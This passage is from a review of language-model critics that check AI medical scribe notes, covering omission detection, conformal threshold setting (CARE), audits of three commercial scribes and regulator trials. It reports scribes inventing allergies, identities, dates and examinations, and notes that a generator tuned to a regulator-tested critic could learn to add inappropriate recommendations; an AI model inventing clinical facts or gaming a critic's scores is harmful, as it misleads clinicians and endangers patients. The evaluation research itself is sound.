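4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The doctor sees "penicillin allergy" with the supporting quotation from the transcript.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. For critical omissions, the detection rate was 39.7%.

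How the verdicts on individual facts are combined matters as much as the list of facts. A simpler version from an existing method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any was missing, so it flagged 98.7% of complete notes. Averaging the verdicts has the opposite problem and misses most omissions, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On the 47 unseen consultations, averaging caught 7.6% of omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Looking only for absent critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

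The grades that trigger the flags are less certain. A physician on the research team graded ten of the triggering facts without seeing the model's grades and considered only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and all ten as clinically relevant. A hospital using this pipeline can therefore expect some flags for facts that are worth recording but not urgent, such as the patient's age.

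The pipeline is also poor at finding additions and alterations, since an invented examination does not remove any fact from the list. When the researchers used its average as a score, *D* on added or altered content was 0.661, lower than for any of the eight simple critics. A hospital would need a separate critic for those errors. CARE, a safety layer for medical summaries, also checks for them separately.

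### One prompt with time to reason

The second repair came from a prompt that GEPA wrote during its first search. The prompt told the model to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one, and then check the note's statements against the transcript. The researchers first ran it with reasoning switched off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens, which left the model no room to carry out the procedure. Under those settings, it flagged notes with an omission only slightly more often than complete ones (23.0% versus 21.9%).

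With the unchanged prompt, a high reasoning setting and a 12,000-token limit, most of the complete notes scored exactly 10 out of 10, so flagging any lower score became a workable rule. For the evolved prompt, the table uses the majority verdict of three runs.

| | Pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
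| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| *D*, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What the flag tells the doctor | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The evolved prompt catches more omissions, but the doctor has to compare the whole note with the transcript to find out why it scored nine. The prompt also asks the model to list what is missing, but the study used only the score. Fox and colleagues put the price of one run at a tenth of the pipeline's, but the 36.9% result took three runs, which would cost about $0.14. Single runs caught slightly more, with false-alarm rates of up to 9.8%.

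*EmbedKDECheck* (2025) looks for omissions using far less computing power than either repair. Small language-processing models represent words from the source and the summary as numbers, and anomaly detection then looks for what the summary lacks. Its developers tested it on French medical texts. The two projects used different data, so their results do not show which method catches more omissions.

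The researchers compared several critics on the 47 unseen consultations to find out how much of the improvement comes from listing facts and how much from extra reasoning. The values are *D* on omissions.

| Critic | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one score for the note | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same prompt with a list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt with worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
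| Evolved prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

The evidence suggests that the pipeline scores higher because of its separate verdicts. Giving a plain critic the list closed only about a third of the gap to the pipeline, and with both the list and reasoning the critic still scored only 0.699. The pipeline scored 0.786 in a shorter version without severity grades and 0.762 in its full version.

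The evidence for the evolved prompt is weaker. With the same reasoning setting, the plain prompt scored 0.670 and the evolved prompt scored 0.669. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also give complete notes a perfect score, which would allow a similar flagging rule. The improvement in single-note detection may therefore come more from reasoning than from the inventory of facts.

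A check with Gemini 3.1 Pro supports the same conclusion. In two of the original eight designs, it again had a higher *D* on added or altered content (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683). But the better of the two, a plain prompt that asked for one score, flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of complete notes. When the researchers flagged every score below 10, those rates rose to 44.9% and 9.6%. No GPT-5.4 critic in the original eight performed nearly as well. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of reasoning.

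Ordinary critics thus could not usefully flag omissions when they ran on GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but Gemini was an exception. The pipeline still had a small advantage when Gemini checked its facts, catching 22.1% of omissions compared with 16.5% for the plain Gemini critic at the same 2.1% false-alarm rate.

The test may also be circular, because the pipeline lists facts from a transcript, as the team did to build the benchmark, and the same model did the listing in both. However, the simpler recipe used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and its average score separated the pairs about as well. The physician on the team also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple critic disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Composo sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline, but it has released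 the benchmark, the prompts and most of the critics' verdicts, so other groups can repeat the tests.

### Facts that appear twice

Both repairs fail when a fact removed from one section still appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a doctor records an abnormal examination finding under "Examination" and mentions it again under "Impression". Without the first statement, the examination reads as normal, but the impression still relies on the finding. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The evolved prompt flagged four (7.0%), barely above its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

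A critic could reasonably pass such a note, because the information is still there. Fox and colleagues object that it is often in the wrong place. In 55 of 61 cases across the full benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. A clinician who looks only at the allergy list will not see an allergy recorded in the plan. But in 37 of the 61, the remaining statement was in the assessment or plan, which many readers would check. These cases are closer to misfiling than to omission, and excluding them raises the detection rate to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the evolved prompt.

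The team suggests checking each section separately, so that a critic looks for an examination finding under "Examination", but has not tested this. The critic would need information about which facts belong in which section, and it might flag notes that are just organised differently.

### Notes from commercial scribes

Real drafts may lack several facts, but each benchmark note lacks only one chosen fact. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers ran three critics on notes from their companion audit of commercial scribes. They used all 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 of the 388 with no error found. Each critic kept its threshold from the benchmark.

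| Critic | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection and apparent false alarms both rose. If the 174 notes are typical of all 388, about 34% of the pipeline's flags would be on notes with a verified omission, compared with 30% for the evolved prompt and 41% for the simple critic. These estimates are pessimistic because the audit used a strict standard, and some of the notes that passed probably do lack relevant facts. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both settings, but found an average of 2.0 missing from the commercial notes, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark.

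In 34 of the 45 notes the pipeline correctly flagged, or about three in four, a flag matched the omission the audit had verified, such as a wrist fracture. This figure is rough because the researchers matched the descriptions by shared words, and a stricter cut-off would have reduced the number to 26.

The evolved prompt became more selective when the researchers lowered its threshold to flag only scores below 8. It then flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. On the same assumption as before, about 58% of those flags would be correct. However, the researchers chose this threshold using the same notes on which they measured the result, which tends to overstate a critic's performance. The right threshold may also depend on the product. At the original threshold, the prompt flagged between 30% and 71% of the notes with no verified error, depending on which of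 the three scribes had written them.

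## Setting flag thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A hospital that deploys a critic has to choose the score threshold for flagging text. Flagging less text reduces false alarms but misses more errors, as Fox and colleagues found when they changed the evolved prompt's threshold.

Developers often keep a default threshold such as 0.5, or pick the one with the best F1 score. Neither choice limits how many errors get through. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran several critics at 0.5 and counted the documents in which at least one hallucinated sentence went unflagged. The share exceeded a 15% limit in five of seven combinations of critic and dataset. In one of the other two, an entailment model met the limit but flagged 58% of the sentences in short radiology summaries, when flagging 40% would have been enough. Thresholds chosen for the best F1 exceeded the limit in 22 of 30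 tests.

CARE instead uses a set of labelled documents to choose thresholds for which the team can prove an upper limit on missed errors.

### From scores to a threshold

CARE's critic, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence of a summary five times. Each rating is supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average of the five is the sentence's support score. CARE flags every sentence with a score at or below a threshold λ.

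To choose λ, a hospital needs a calibration set, which is a collection of *n* documents with labelled hallucinations. A document counts as a failure if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence that the critic does not flag. *R̂*(λ) is the share of calibration documents that fail at threshold λ, and α is the highest failure rate the hospital will accept. CARE takes the smallest λ, and so the fewest flags, for which

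(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × *R̂*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the hospital has 99 labelled discharge summaries and sets α at 0.15. The left side is then the number of failures plus one, divided by 100. The counts below are invented.

| Flag scores up to | Summaries that fail (of 99) | Left side of the rule | Flags per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
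| 0.6 | 13 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 29 |

The hospital would use a threshold of 0.6. If "continued on warfarin" scores 0.2, the doctor sees a flag. If all five readings miss the cardiology entry, the sentence scores 1, and only a threshold that flags every sentence would catch it.

The added 1 stands for the next summary, which nobody has labelled. Suppose someone had labelled it and then chosen the lowest threshold at which at most 15 of the 100 summaries fail. If the new summary comes from the same stream as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of failing is at most 15%. The real rule counts the new summary as a failure in advance, so its threshold is never lower than this imaginary one. A higher threshold can only add flags, which can't turn a success into a failure, so the 15% limit also holds for the real rule.

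*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to prove that the method works for any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The paper also shows that if the loss can rise, it can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

The guarantee holds even if the critic's scores are poor, but a worse critic has to flag more sentences to meet it. On visit notes, GPT-5-mini met the 15% limit by flagging 13.7% of sentences, while an entailment model had to flag 48.3%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run itself, had to flag every sentence.

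The limit is also a percentage of all documents, including those with no hallucination to miss. At the error rate that Asgari and colleagues found, about 35% of notes would contain a hallucination, so a 15% limit would let the critic miss something in 43% of the notes that contain one. One of their best experiments had three hallucinations in 25 notes, so at most 12% of notes contained one. A critic that flagged nothing would meet the 15% limit there, so a hospital with a good generator needs a much lower α.

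### Two gates for omissions

For omissions, CARE marks sentences in the source. The critic scores each source sentence for importance and for how clearly the summary leaves it out (non-coverage). CARE shows the doctor a sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds. The loss for a document is the fraction of its omissions that CARE does not show, or zero if there are no omissions.

The two thresholds have to be set together. In the telephone consultation, the patient's remark about penicillin might score 1 for importance but only 0.4 for non-coverage, because some of the five readings treat the choice of doxycycline as a sign that the note reflects the allergy. A hospital that calibrates only the importance threshold would show the remark. If it later hides everything with a non-coverage score below 0.5 to save the doctors time, it would hide the remark too, and the calibration did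 not account for omissions missed this way. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated second threshold like this, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset.

Using importance alone is safe, but it unnecessarily shows the doctor important sentences that the summary already covers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used an importance threshold to build summaries from sentences copied from the source, where every important sentence belongs in the output. When Bedi and colleagues adapted this approach to check finished visit notes, it showed 57.3% of the source sentences, compared with 29.3% for CARE.

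The rule for hallucinations needs a single threshold that runs from fewer flags to more. With two thresholds, one pair can be looser on importance and stricter on coverage than another. Simply picking the pair that looks best on the calibration set could reward luck. CARE therefore uses a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*:

1. Before looking at any calibration results, CARE puts 441 pairs of thresholds in order of their sum, so that the pairs that show the most sentences generally come first.
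2. It takes each pair in turn and tests the hypothesis that the pair misses more than 15% of omissions on average. The p-value is an upper bound on the probability of calibration results this good if the hypothesis were true.
3. It continues while the p-value is 0.05 or lower and stops at the first pair that fails the test.
4. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows doctors the fewest sentences.

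A bad pair can pass only if the first bad pair in the list passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. The 441 tests therefore carry no more risk of a false pass than one test would. The guarantee covers all the passing pairs at once, so CARE can choose among them by workload.

This certainty requires more labelled documents. The hallucination rule can work with six if none fails. Learn then Test needs at least 19 because, even with no failures, the p-value doesn't fall below 5% until then (0.85<sup>19</sup> is about 4.6%). With 15 documents, CARE falls back to showing the whole source. On visit conversations, it showed an average of 34 sentences when calibrated on 25 documents and 17 when calibrated on 75.

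### Results on five datasets

Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 labelled their hallucinations and omissions. Bedi and colleagues set α at 0.15 for both kinds of error and averaged results over 100 random splits of the documents, with 70% for calibration and 30% for testing.

| Summary (dataset) | Summary sentences flagged | Labelled hallucinations caught | Documents with a missed hallucination | Source sentences shown | Omissions missed per document |
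|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes (ACI-Bench) | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Hospital courses (MIMIC-BHC) | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 10.4% |
| Radiology impressions (MIMIC-CXR) | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| Discharge summaries (private) | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| Research abstracts (SumPubMed) | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 7.4% |

Both error rates stayed below 15% on average in every dataset. GPT-5 labelled 4.4% to 8.5% of sentences as hallucinated, which, combined with these results, implies that 22% to 49% of the hallucination flags were correct. On visit notes, moving GPT-5-mini from the default threshold to the calibrated one cut the failure rate from 18.3% to 12.2% and raised the share of flagged sentences by only two percentage points.

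The omission results are much less practical because, on all three datasets with long sources, CARE had to show the doctor 62% to 72% of the source to meet the limit. The private discharge records averaged 359 sentences, and CARE showed 236 of them. About 19% of those repeated text already shown, because clinicians copy passages from note to note. Most of the reading was probably unnecessary. In a sample of the hospital courses, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of source sentences as omissions, which would make nearly four in five of the sentences shown false alarms.

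Even with that much reading, CARE missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents. The guarantee still holds because it limits the average fraction of omissions missed. Missing one of 20 omissions is a loss of only 0.05, whether the omitted fact is a penicillin allergy or a routine blood count. The method could give serious omissions more weight, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights to use.

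A hospital could apply the same rule to whole summaries, releasing those with good scores and rejecting the rest. Bedi and colleagues tried two versions of this, which kept to about the same limit but rejected between 28% and 84% of summaries. On one dataset, the stricter version rejected 73% of the summaries without hallucinations. CARE's flags leave the draft intact, though someone still has to act on them.

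Another option is to delete doubtful claims, an approach Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). This can leave very little text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès show a chatbot's answer about the shingles vaccine that loses nearly everything under a 90% guarantee. Keeping most of the answer meant lowering the guarantee to 63%. Deleting a correct claim from a discharge summary also creates an omission.

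### What the guarantee covers

The 15% limit is an average over documents. If five in seven admissions are routine and the critic fails on 5% of those, it can fail on 40% of the complicated ones and still average 15%. Cherian and colleagues explain that, without strong assumptions, a system can give an exact guarantee for every individual case only if its output is useless. Separate guarantees for several groups are possible, so a hospital could calibrate surgical and medical summaries separately if it had enough labelled examples of both.

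In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) found that a low overall error rate hid higher rates in some sections of drug labels. GPT-4.1 extracted facts from 1,000 labels, and 2.3% were wrong, so the software could accept all of them under a 5% error limit. But when Shrestha and Kim applied the limit to each section separately, the software had to reject 60% of the facts about drug interactions and all of those about use in children.

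For hallucinations, the failure rate is also averaged over calibration sets, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many hospitals each drew their own sample, their average failure rate would be at most 15%, but a hospital with an unlucky sample could exceed that rate for as long as it kept its threshold. The omission guarantee is stronger in this respect, because each hospital has at least a 95% chance of getting thresholds that meet the limit.

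Finally, the guarantee covers only errors that GPT-5 labelled. On visit notes, GPT-5 identified 48% of the sentences that clinicians considered hallucinated. To test the thresholds against clinicians' judgment, Bedi and colleagues applied them to 46 documents that two clinicians had labelled independently. CARE flagged 73 (88%) of the 83 sentences that the clinicians marked as hallucinated. The 83 includes some sentences twice because both clinicians marked them, so there were only about 53 different sentences.

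The critic did well here partly because it gave low scores to many sentences that GPT-5 had wrongly labelled as supported. It missed at least one hallucination in 11% of the 46 documents by one clinician's labels and 9% by the other's, but on the 15 visit notes these figures were 20% and 27%. It missed 6.7% of the omissions in those notes according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other. With only 15 notes, a single document changes the failure rate by seven points. Most of the 46 documents had also been in the calibration set, although with GPT-5's labels.

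The type of labelling mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to models that describe images, flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random. The error rate fell almost to zero, but the system abstained 77% of the time instead of 25%, probably because most claims were true and so most flips marked true claims as errors. Labels that miss real errors have the opposite effect. When Bedi and colleagues hid half of the hallucination labels at random, the failure rate rose to between 16.7% and 25.8%. Labels that miss the same errors as the critic are more worrying than labels that miss errors at random.

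### A new hospital, note type or generator

The proof assumes that the next document resembles the calibration documents. If a fifth of a new hospital's summaries are of a kind missing from the calibration set, then in the worst case the critic fails on all of them, and the limit rises from 15% to 32% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 100%).

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a more general limit, for any difference in distribution between the calibration documents and the new one:

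expected loss ≤ α + Σ TV(*Z*<sub>i</sub>, *Z*<sub>new</sub>)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same event. The sum includes every calibration document. With 99 documents and a distance of only 1% each, the limit becomes 114%, which guarantees nothing because it is above 100%. Actual performance may still be fine, but the hospital would have to measure it.

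CARE's omission thresholds held up fairly well when Bedi and colleagues applied them to other datasets without recalibration. The average share of omissions missed was at most 15% in 19 of 20 transfers and 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had some margin because they missed only 2% to 10% of omissions on the datasets used to calibrate them. The hallucination threshold has less margin. After calibration on short private discharge summaries, it failed on 17.5% of long ones, which have more sentences where an error can be missed.

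Other methods in this family have failed much more badly. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a model that predicts kidney disease was supposed to include the right answer in its output for 90% of patients, but it did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from another hospital's records. That task involves no text, but the guarantee rests on the same assumption. The guarantee can also break when errors become more or less common, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows for diagnoses. A critic could therefore exceed its limit even on notes that look familiar if the generator starts making more mistakes.

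A software update can therefore put the guarantee at risk. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a claim filter on text written by GPT-4 and applied it to text written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers free of false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Calibrating on the smaller model's own claims avoided the mismatch.

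Recalibration restores the limit but can greatly change the workload. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with other generators and recalibrated, the failure rate stayed between 11.1% and 14.5%. But CARE had to flag 37.8% of the sentences in Gemini 2.5 Pro's visit notes and 62.0% of those in GPT-5's, compared with 13.7% for Llama's. The team suggests this is because the critic rates more of these models' sentences as only partly supported. A hospital that switched to one of them could keep its guarantee but get too many flags to use.

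A hospital could not tell from the flags alone that the guarantee had failed, because the flags don't show the errors that were missed. It would need newly labelled documents after each major change to check. With labels from GPT-5, the whole calibration process costs between $0.58 for 100 radiology reports and $114 for 100 private discharge summaries. Using clinicians' labels would remove the dependence on a model's judgement, but at the pace of the clinicians in *VeriFact*, one person would need almost 150 hours to label every sentence in 100 of those discharge summaries, not counting any search for omissions.

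## Audits of deployed AI scribes by panels of critics

Critics can also audit a scribe product by counting the errors in a large sample of its notes. A hospital needs this count to choose between products and to estimate how many of a critic's flags will be right. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes this way and then measured how much the count depended on which critics produced it.

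### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The three products wrote notes on the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio and wrote one note per consultation. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes, using different templates. Two of the products each lack notes for one consultation, which leaves 565 notes.

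The audit had four stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript in 12 separate passes. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. The team dropped those rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, models from different families, each reviewed every remaining candidate alongside the full note and transcript. The prompt told them to refute a candidate if they could defensibly do so, and to refute it when in doubt.
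4. Both models upheld 423 candidates and both refuted 4,663. GPT-5.4 decided the remaining 812 and upheld 195 of them.

The audit produced 618 verified findings, about a tenth of the candidates reviewed. The model calls cost about $530, or less than a dollar per note. Several passes often found the same error, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

At least one finding survived in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against treating these rates as a ranking, partly because Scribe A worked from transcripts and the others from audio. In 30 of its own scripts, the team had planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. These did not inflate the overall rate, since only 18.3% of the notes on those scripts had a finding, compared with 43.4%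 of the notes on the British recordings.

The five largest groups account for more than half of the findings.

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Doctor's spoken diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| "Yesterday" and similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
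| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |

In one consultation, the doctor prescribed Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, and Scribe C recorded cetirizine, an antihistamine. In another, a patient with chest pain answered inaudibly when asked about allergies, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In a third, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but Scribe A recorded that the patient had received the splint. As with the warfarin error, a critic that checks each claim separately could miss this error if it retrieved the proposal without the correction.

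None of the products had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. The share of notes with a finding falls to 27.3% if invented identities are excluded, and to 24.8% if invented dates are excluded as well. These two kinds of error make up 22% of all findings, but only 37 of the 177 notes with such errors had no other findings.

The 24.8% figure does not estimate how a scribe connected to a record would perform, because a record might also prevent other errors, such as wrong medicines. The exclusion also makes Scribe B look worst instead of Scribe C, as Scribe C drops from 42.3% to 30.3% and Scribe B from 40.4% to 31.9%. The gap between them is too small to be meaningful with or without the exclusion.

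### One set of candidates, four error rates

To measure the critics' own effect on the count, the team had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, this time with instructions to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, settings and evidence stayed the same.

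Fox and colleagues call this instruction lenient because it accepts candidate errors more readily, which raises the error rate. *Beyond Literal Summarization* uses the word for a critic that judged the notes less strictly and so produced a lower error rate.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
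| Both, with GPT-5.4 for split decisions | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude changed 902 verdicts from refuted to verified and none in the other direction. It also upheld every candidate that the full panel had upheld. The two instructions therefore behave much like two thresholds on one scale. A buyer could honestly be told either that 28% of these notes contain an error or that 97% do.

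The choice of model family also had a large effect. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged 63 notes and Claude flagged 32, so Claude passed at least 31 of the notes that GPT-5.5 flagged.

The panel of Claude and GPT-5.5 flagged 27.8% of notes, the same share as Claude alone. When the two models disagreed, the candidate survived only if GPT-5.4 upheld it, and across the whole audit GPT-5.4 refuted 617 of the 812 split cases. It agreed with Claude in 531 of them, although it comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5. Adding a second model family therefore barely changed the rate but did change which candidates survived. It also could not recover errors that Claude had missed in the first stage, because GPT-5.5 never received them, and models from different families can miss the same errors.

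### Why the audit found so few omissions

The strict instruction also affected which kinds of error survived. The table shows the results for selected kinds across the full audit.

| Kind of candidate error | Candidates reviewed | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
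| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A critic can settle a dispute about a dose by finding the number in the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a fact is a matter of judgement. A critic told to refute every candidate error it defensibly can will usually find a reason to do so. The effect is clearest for misplaced text, where the strict panel upheld 4.3% of candidate errors in the sample of 115 notes and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

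This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier human audits. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as invented content, it would have upheld about 315 of the 1,284 candidate omissions instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest class.

The team had GPT-5.5 examine 40 of the refused omissions. It judged 26 of the facts immaterial or unnecessary in that kind of note, and found ten elsewhere in the note. It considered three refusals mistaken and the remaining candidate spurious. A physician on the team then reviewed ten of the 40, including those three, and judged none of them wrongly refused, but abstained on two and saw only part of the note for most items.

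The panel's results are closer to those of human reviewers when measured by the number of affected notes instead of the number of errors. The panel verified an omission in 15.4% of notes. Medical Economics (2026) reported a pilot in which 18% of 356 notes from routine use had omissions. The physicians in that pilot reviewed their own notes and judged 94.7% free of significant errors. The two omission rates could be close by chance, since the notes, reviewers and standards all differed.

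### Clinicians who accepted almost every flag

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work. For each item, they saw the alleged error, the supporting quotations, the full note and the full transcript, but not the panel's verdict. One was the physician on the research team, and the other had no part in the study and received different items.

| Clinician | Verified findings accepted | Refused candidates accepted |
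|---|---|---|
| Physician on the team | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

Taken alone, the verified findings suggest a precision of at least 95%, with 95% intervals that extend as low as about 76%. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 candidates that the panel had rejected.

That might be because the refuted candidates were real errors. The team drew them from 1,697 candidates that the panel had refuted despite rating them highly important. The strict instruction allowed the panel to refute a real discrepancy as a normal documentation convention, even though a clinician might still want it corrected.

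Another possibility is that clinicians tend to accept a plausible flag when it comes with a quotation. Someone who accepted every flag without reading it would have given the same answer as these two clinicians on 45 of the 46 items. The samples included no flags known to be false, so there was no way to tell whether the clinicians were judging the flags carefully or just agreeing with them. The team could have tested this by planting some false flags, such as one for a missing allergy that the note plainly lists.

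The clinicians seem to have read the items. They disagreed with the models' severity grades on seven of the 32 findings they accepted and graded. The independent clinician spent 44 minutes on 16 items, including almost 14 minutes on a missing diagnosis, which required reading the whole transcript. But a clinician can read the evidence carefully and still accept a flag when in doubt.

Clinicians in another study accepted a smaller share of flags. Fox and colleagues cite *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (Bergman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on Gwet's AC1. It would have been about 0.95 if each of them had accepted 45 of every 46 flags, so they must have rejected many. The flags in that study may have been worse, so the comparison does not show that the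 two clinicians in the audit were too agreeable.

If the clinicians were right and the sample was typical, the panel discarded almost three times as many genuine findings as it published, and far more notes may contain an error than the headline figure of 31.3%. If the clinicians agreed too readily, the panel's precision may be well below 95%. The clinicians accepted verified and refused candidates at about the same rate, so their answers provide no evidence that the panel can tell real errors from false ones.

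The audit did not use any products from Composo, the team's employer. Fox and colleagues have published the prompts, the findings and the models' verdicts, so other researchers can repeat the clinicians' test with false flags added. The team could not publish the notes because of the scribes' terms of use.

### Evaluations by vendors and a regulator

Vendors have also reported error rates that depend on how strict the critic's standard is. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Augnito's study, treats its lenient standard as the correct one because the resulting error rate was close to the human annotators' rate. In the study's published example, the lenient critic accepted a plan to consider referring a patient to a gastroenterologist. The doctor never mentioned a referral, but guidelines recommend one if symptoms persist. A colleague who read the note would think the doctor had planned it.

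The study also cites a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy as evidence that the lenient critic still catches fabrications, but neither appears in the note printed with the paper. That note does give a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. In the transcript, the patient says he smoked for about 15 years but not how much. The paper does not list the pack-year figure among the errors.

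Fox and colleagues also describe a vendor study by Bergman and colleagues of 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. The study reports these figures as a range instead of choosing one standard. The clinicians may have missed errors, as physicians did in the PcMED Project's study of replies to patients, or the automated reviewer may have flagged acceptable text.

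In both vendor studies, the higher rate is about four times the lower one. In the audit, the lenient instruction multiplied the share of notes with an error by 3.5. These ratios involve different units and different changes of method, but each is large enough to hide a real difference between products. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate but, as Fox and colleagues point out, provides no standard method for measuring it. Two suppliers could therefore comply with figures that a hospital cannot compare.

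The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has examined a critic more directly. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a trial with Philips, which was developing a model to write the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report. A language model scored impressions from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Two radiologists then reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions and said whether they agreed with each score.

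| Quality scored | Radiologists' verdicts that agreed with the critic |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 84% |
| Groundedness (support in the report) | 78% |
| Accuracy | 75% |
| Completeness | 65% |

The critic and the radiologists agreed least on completeness. The critic tended to count an omission as a failure of groundedness, while the radiologists counted it only as a failure of completeness. The critic also favoured high scores such as 9 and scored impressions higher when they contained recommendations, including some that the radiologists considered inappropriate. A generator tuned to raise this critic's scores could learn to recommend surgery, which radiologists regard as outside their role.

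The radiologists judged scores that the critic had already given, so their agreement may also partly reflect a readiness to accept those scores. Philips also tested the critic by planting errors in the reports, but the case study's conclusions give no detection rate. The regulator presents the trial as exploratory and says the results do not imply any deficiency in the product, which was at an early stage of development.

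### Critics on notes from real visits

The audit used commercial products but no real patients. Suki, another scribe vendor, has published results from routine use. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) ran critics on 1,446 notes that clinicians had rated from 1 to 5. Each critic looked for one kind of problem, such as invented sentences or omitted facts, and could not see the rating.

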